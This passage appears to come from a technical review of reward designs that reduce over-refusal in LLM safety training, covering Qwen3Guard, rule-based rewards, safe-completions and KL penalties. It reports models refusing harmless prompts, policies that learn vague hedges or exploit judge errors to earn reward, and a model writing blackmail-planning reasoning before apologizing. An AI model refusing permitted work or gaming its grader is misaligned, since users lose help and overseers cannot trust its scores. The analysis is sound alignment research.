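As further evidence for a cautious period, Lambert notes that complaints about refusals faded quickly. Developers came to agree on a narrower set of harms, and benchmarks such as XSTest made over-refusal easy to measure. The drop in complaints suggests that over-refusal is avoidable, but developers could have reduced it either by using better labels or by learning to counteract a drift toward refusing. The refusal rates in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, are ambiguous in the same way because they reflect all the training stages together, including any added to reduce over-refusal.

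Lambert also observes that a model can be much harder to change after extensive training of this kind. To remove over-refusal, for example, it is often better to start again from the pretrained model. A model may therefore learn to refuse too much from cautious labels, and the difficulty of retraining it helps explain why it can keep doing so after those labels are no longer used.

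## Rewards and prompt mixes that make refusing less attractive

Learned over-refusal can be hard to remove, so developers have good reason to prevent it during safety training. They can change the reward so that a refusal no longer scores as well as a good answer, or add harmless prompts on which refusing scores badly. They can also penalize changes in how the model treats harmless prompts, or give extra weight to kinds of response that have become rare. Each remedy targets one of the four premises, but the policy may then fall back on something else, such as a vague answer that no judge marks as unsafe.

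### Penalizing refusals outright

The most direct comparison comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3Guard is a family of moderation models that label responses as safe, unsafe or controversial and detect refusals. The team used one of them as the judge while training Qwen3-4B with a variant of GRPO. All the training prompts were harmful, and the team kept only those on which the original model gave both safe and unsafe responses in eight tries.

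The first reward was a pure safety reward: 1 if the judge labeled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The second, called hybrid, also uses a helpfulness score H from another reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,H) & \text{if the response is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\,H) & \text{if it is a refusal} \\ H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This removes premise 1, because a refusal can no longer earn more than −5. If a safe answer has a helpfulness score of 0, answering beats refusing when more than half of the answers are safe. If the score is 5, answering beats refusing when more than a third are safe.

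The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, using two judges other than Qwen3Guard. The table shows the results with reasoning switched off.

| Training | Prompts refused | Safe responses (WildGuard) | Safe responses (Qwen3-235B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Safety reward only | 96.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Hybrid reward | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |

Most of the refusals under the safety-only reward were appropriate, because 90.5% of the test prompts were harmful. But if the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model must also have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts. With reasoning switched on, it refused 95.2% of all prompts, which implies that it refused at least about half of the harmless ones. This is strong evidence for the original claim, since the reward, the prompts and the refusal rate are all known.

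Because every training prompt was harmful, the hybrid reward penalized the model for refusing requests that deserved a refusal. The trained model rarely refused, yet WildGuard rated nearly all of its responses safe. The model must have handled most harmful requests in other ways, such as redirecting the user or answering without the dangerous part.

Those replies replace refusals as the hybrid model's fallback, and they are harder to judge. The two judges almost agreed about the safety-only model but differed by nearly 12 points on the hybrid one. The stricter judge rated 13.5% of the hybrid model's responses unsafe, compared with 0.3% for the safety-only model. With reasoning on, the hybrid model scored 4.7 points lower than the original model on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but higher on a test of general helpfulness.

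A developer can penalize refusals only on harmless prompts, which avoids punishing appropriate ones. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that can look up safety rules before responding. On harmless prompts that look sensitive, a safe refusal earned a reward of 0.5 and a safe answer earned 1.5. On harmful prompts, any safe response, including a refusal, earned 1.5.

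The models first learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, average over-refusal on five test sets was 5.1% before any training, 15.0% after imitation and 4.3% after reinforcement learning. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts also rose during reinforcement learning, from 97.2% to 99.0%. So reinforcement learning can undo over-refusal caused by imitation if the reward favors answering.

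Much of that improvement came from one test set, OR-Bench-Hard, where over-refusal fell from 43.8% to 5.2%. The harmless training prompts also came from OR-Bench. The drop was smaller on XSTest, from 12.4% to 5.6%. Qwen3Guard both supplied the safety and compliance rewards and judged the results, so the tests could have missed errors in Qwen3Guard's judgments that the model had learned to exploit.

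A more basic weakness is that the reward can favor an unsafe answer over a refusal. It adds 0.5 for safety and 1 for compliance, so by the published formula an unsafe answer to a sensitive-looking prompt earns 1, twice as much as a refusal. If someone mislabels a harmful prompt as harmless, the policy earns more by complying than by refusing, however dangerous the answer is.

### Different targets for different prompts

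OpenAI's 2024 paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* had already set different target responses for different prompts, distinguishing hard refusals, soft refusals and compliance. A hard refusal briefly apologizes and says the model can't help, for example when a user asks for advice on committing a crime. When a user expresses a wish for self-harm, a soft refusal acknowledges the user's feelings but declines to give methods. Other prompts call for a full answer, including those that discuss harmful material without asking for more of it.

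To compute the reward, a language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of a response. One statement is that the response contains an apology, and another is that it gives a complete and accurate answer. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only for helpfulness, the φᵢ are features built from the estimated probabilities, and the weights wᵢ make the best kind of response for each prompt score highest. On a prompt that deserves an answer, the rules rank a helpful answer first, an unhelpful attempt second and a refusal last. A vague answer could therefore still be a fallback, but it would earn less than a good one.

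The researchers compared this reward with one trained on human safety ratings. Members of the team then evaluated the responses without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based reward nearly eliminated the extra over-refusal but let some disallowed content through. The difference was smaller on the XSTest prompts that fell under OpenAI's content policy, where the models answered 99.5% of prompts with the rule-based reward and 95.5% with human ratings.

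The model trained on human ratings had at first refused every prompt in the evaluation set that it should have answered. For most harmless prompts, the annotators had not included a low-rated refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many highly rated refusals as low-rated ones. As a result, the reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training data. The researchers fixed the data by adding a low-rated refusal for each harmless prompt.

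This episode supports Lambert's view that over-refusal can start with the data. It also supports the argument about the optimizer, since a policy that always refuses is much more extreme than a reward model that rates refusals and answers about equally.

Prompts are labeled automatically to match them with the right rules. Human labelers disagreed with about 15% of the labels that called for compliance and 10% of those that called for a hard refusal. The method still worked well, so it tolerates some labeling errors, but it is more sensitive to the quality of the grader. The largest grader judged individual statements with 94% accuracy, compared with 44% for the smallest. Over-refusal decreased as the grader became larger, and with a small grader the policy mainly learned to refuse.

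### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

In 2025, OpenAI moved from deciding which prompts to refuse to judging how safe and helpful the response is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where h is the response's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. If the two scores were added, a bare apology would keep the full safety reward. Multiplying them leaves it with almost nothing, since its helpfulness is close to zero. This weakens premise 1 on every prompt without first sorting prompts into those to answer and those to refuse.

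The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining why the model can't comply and suggesting safe alternatives. Suppose an informative refusal is perfectly safe and has a helpfulness of 0.6, while a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9. The answer earns more than the refusal if its average safety is above 0.67. With the safe-verdict rates from the household-chemicals example, careful answers would earn 0.77 to 0.82, compared with 0.6 for the refusal, while careless answers would earn 0.55 to 0.60, no more than the refusal.

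The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, the first with this reward and the second to refuse unsafe requests. Outside reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They judged 90% of the first model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the second's, and found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

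Automatic grading of responses to about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless ones. The new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for illicit help, though its unsafe responses tended to be less harmful.

A higher helpfulness score doesn't always mean fewer refusals. On this scale, a hard refusal scores 1, general safety education 2, and concrete alternatives 3, so a model could gain two points on a malicious prompt and still decline the request. The small gain on harmless prompts is more relevant to over-refusal, but it could also have come from better answers.

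The obvious new fallback is a polite refusal with a list of alternatives. In one published example, a user asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a substance used in fireworks. GPT-5 declines to give numbers, recommends following safety standards, consulting the manufacturer's data and using certified equipment, and offers to draft a checklist for vendors. The model could reuse much of that structure for other technical requests, though it would have to find the relevant standards and equipment each time. If the grader scores generic alternatives highly, the policy may offer them even when it could have answered safely.

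### Adding harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues added prompts on which refusing scores badly, half of them ordinary instructions and half borderline prompts from OR-Bench. A general-purpose reward model scored the answers, and a sigmoid function converted its scores to values between 0 and 1. The safety reward on harmful prompts stayed the same, so a stock apology could still earn the maximum there.

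This remedy works against premise 4, the spread of refusals to harmless prompts. The earlier coupling formula shows why the proportion of harmless prompts matters. Suppose the relative coupling is 0.3, the correct response has the same average reward advantage on both kinds of prompt, and the model refuses in half of its rollouts on harmful prompts. The refusal rate on harmless prompts would then rise to the following levels.

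| Share of harmful prompts | Refusal rate on harmless prompts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | keeps rising |

These levels would fall as the model settled on refusing harmful prompts. But if by then it also refused nearly every harmless prompt, it would have few answers left to learn from.

Kim and colleagues' five mixtures had these same proportions, and refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose in the order the formula predicts. Safety also rose, as measured by four kinds of attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests from HarmBench. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* reports a similar trade-off from varying the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to those it should answer.

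Changing the proportion therefore trades safety against compliance, but including borderline prompts among the harmless ones reduced refusals while maintaining safety. Kim and colleagues also tried training on harmful prompts alone, with the general-purpose reward model in place of the safety reward. This gave a similar trade-off, but mixing prompts produced a wider range of outcomes, including safer ones.

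The mixture may also have helped the model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Kim and colleagues trained two models on equal numbers of each, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't, then projected the models' representations of attacks and safe XSTest prompts into two dimensions. The gap between the two groups was 2.21 for the model that reasoned and 0.88 for the one that didn't. Distances in separate projections aren't strictly comparable, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning reduces coupling.

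On harmful prompts, the policy can still fall back on refusing, which is acceptable as long as the prompts really are harmful. On harmless prompts, the policy has to satisfy a reward model that judges general quality, and a long or ingratiating answer might do that as well as a useful one. The reward on these prompts includes no separate safety check, so harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless are also a risk.

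One of the models that Kim and colleagues tested for comparison was trained with circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts a model's internal state when a request is harmful. It responded to many harmless XSTest prompts with gibberish, which counted as refusing, though a test that looked only for apologies would have missed it.

### A separate reward and KL penalty for harmless prompts

Chen and colleagues also train on both kinds of prompt, but they change the reward and the KL penalty on the harmless ones. Their reward model gives each response a safety score, a utility score and an honesty score. On harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score. On harmless prompts, it is

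$$R = \min\!\left(r_s,\ \frac{r_s + r_u + r_o}{3}\right)$$

where r_s, r_u and r_o are the scores for safety, utility and honesty. A response with invalid formatting gets 0 on either kind of prompt. Taking the minimum prevents a useful but unsafe answer from earning more than its safety score, and a safe but useless one from earning more than its average.

The invented scores below show how this compares with multiplying safety by utility, as in safe-completion training.

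| Response to a harmless prompt | Safety | Utility | Honesty | Minimum rule | Safety × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Vague answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Full answer, judged safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Full answer, judged risky | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Both rules score a safe, full answer highest. But the minimum rule still gives a stock refusal two thirds of the maximum score, more than it gives a full answer that the judge rates as risky. It also scores a vague answer almost as high as a good one. If the judge often rates safe answers as risky, a policy could learn to hedge, and XSTest wouldn't detect that because a hedged answer isn't a refusal.

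The KL penalty applies only to harmless prompts, where it keeps the policy close to the model from before safety training. It therefore doesn't slow safety training on harmful prompts. If learning to refuse harmful prompts starts to make the model refuse harmless ones, the penalty discourages that change even when the reward doesn't.

Chen and colleagues removed each part in turn while training Qwen3-8B.

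| New reward on harmless prompts | KL penalty on harmless prompts | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.4% |
| No | Yes | 7.8% |
| Yes | No | 6.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2% |

Each change cuts over-refusal by about half, and together they nearly eliminate it. Their effects don't seem to overlap, which makes sense if one changes what the policy gains by refusing and the other limits drift from any cause. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The two middle figures may be averages over several runs, since they don't correspond to a whole number of the 250 prompts, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

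The reduction came without an obvious loss of safety. With the complete method, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to about 2% of harmful prompts on average. About 50% of rollouts on harmful prompts were safe, both with and without the new reward and KL penalty. The complete method also worked on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which had refused 25.6% of the safe XSTest prompts after plain GRPO and now refused 0.4%. Its average rate of harmful responses fell from 13% to 8%, although its rate on HarmBench alone was slightly higher than with plain GRPO. The complete method also includes imitation of safe responses and a filter for uninformative rollouts, so these results can't be attributed to the reward and KL penalty alone.

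This kind of penalty preserves the starting model's faults as well as its strengths. Qwen3-8B rarely refused safe XSTest prompts before training, so it was a good model to stay close to. If a developer started with a model that already refused a third of those prompts, the same penalty would make those refusals harder to remove.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answering

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* rewards the model on harmful prompts for reasoning in a harmful way and then giving a safe answer. Exploring a dangerous interpretation is meant to make the model better at recognizing when a prompt is harmless. If this works, it weakens premise 4 by helping the model distinguish similar prompts.

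The same moderation classifier scores the reasoning and the answer. The reward for the reasoning is its highest harm score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its highest harm score. A separate reward covers helpfulness on harmless prompts.

In the first version, the researchers added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response. In this run, answers to harmless prompts became less helpful as the reasoning grew more harmful, which the researchers attribute partly to the shared KL budget. They didn't test this by giving harmful and harmless prompts separate budgets. One weakness of their explanation is that the KL coefficient was fixed at 0.001, so the penalty for changing the response to one prompt didn't depend on how much the policy had changed on another. A simpler explanation is that training on one kind of prompt also changes responses to the other,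 because both use the same weights. Either explanation would be a reason to apply the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, as Chen and colleagues do.

In the final version, reasoning tokens get an advantage based on the reasoning reward, and answer tokens get one based on the answer reward. Training skips rollouts whose answer advantage is zero, so the reasoning doesn't keep changing once all the answers are equally safe.

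The researchers compared three rewards, using a score that combines resistance to attacks with the share of harmless prompts answered.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.892 |
| Reasoning and answer, applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
| Reasoning and answer, applied separately | 0.930 |

The combined score is the square root of the average of the two squared rates. A model that resisted every attack and refused every harmless prompt would still score 0.71, so the score penalizes over-refusal only lightly. The whole-response version also scores higher than the answer-only one, even though the researchers say it made over-refusal worse. The final version's gain is encouraging, but the score alone doesn't show how much of it came from answering more harmless prompts.

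The drawback is that the model writes harmful reasoning on purpose. In a published example, it starts planning how to blackmail someone, then stops and apologizes. A developer could hide the reasoning from users, but anyone with access to the model's full output could read it. The apology also shows that a stock refusal still works as a fallback on harmful prompts. A policy might even learn a routine of alarming thoughts followed by an apology, although the researchers report that the reasoning stays relevant to the prompt.

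### Giving more weight to rare responses

Changing the reward helps only if the policy still produces answers that can earn it. Several remedies therefore target premise 3, that a policy which always refuses stops learning. The log-probability objective gives rare successes more influence, and the generous-then-cut schedule builds skill before refusing can compete with answering. Having the model report its confidence removes the option to decline during training.

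Wang and colleagues use another method to keep one behavior from crowding out another. Their models tended to look up the safety rules too often, so most rollouts in a group used the lookup tool. They multiply each rollout's advantage by a weight that is larger for the less common behavior. In a group with seven lookups and one direct response, the basic formula gives the direct response a weight of 4 and each lookup 0.57. The full formula adds a setting for the strength of this effect and limits on the weights.

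A developer could apply the same weighting to answers and refusals, so that in a group with one answer and seven refusals, the answer has as much weight as all the refusals together. But the weight is always positive, so it can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one. If the judge marks the rare answer as unsafe, the update suppresses it four times as strongly as it would without the weighting. The weighting would therefore speed recovery only under a reward that favors answering, and could make answers disappear sooner under a pure safety reward.
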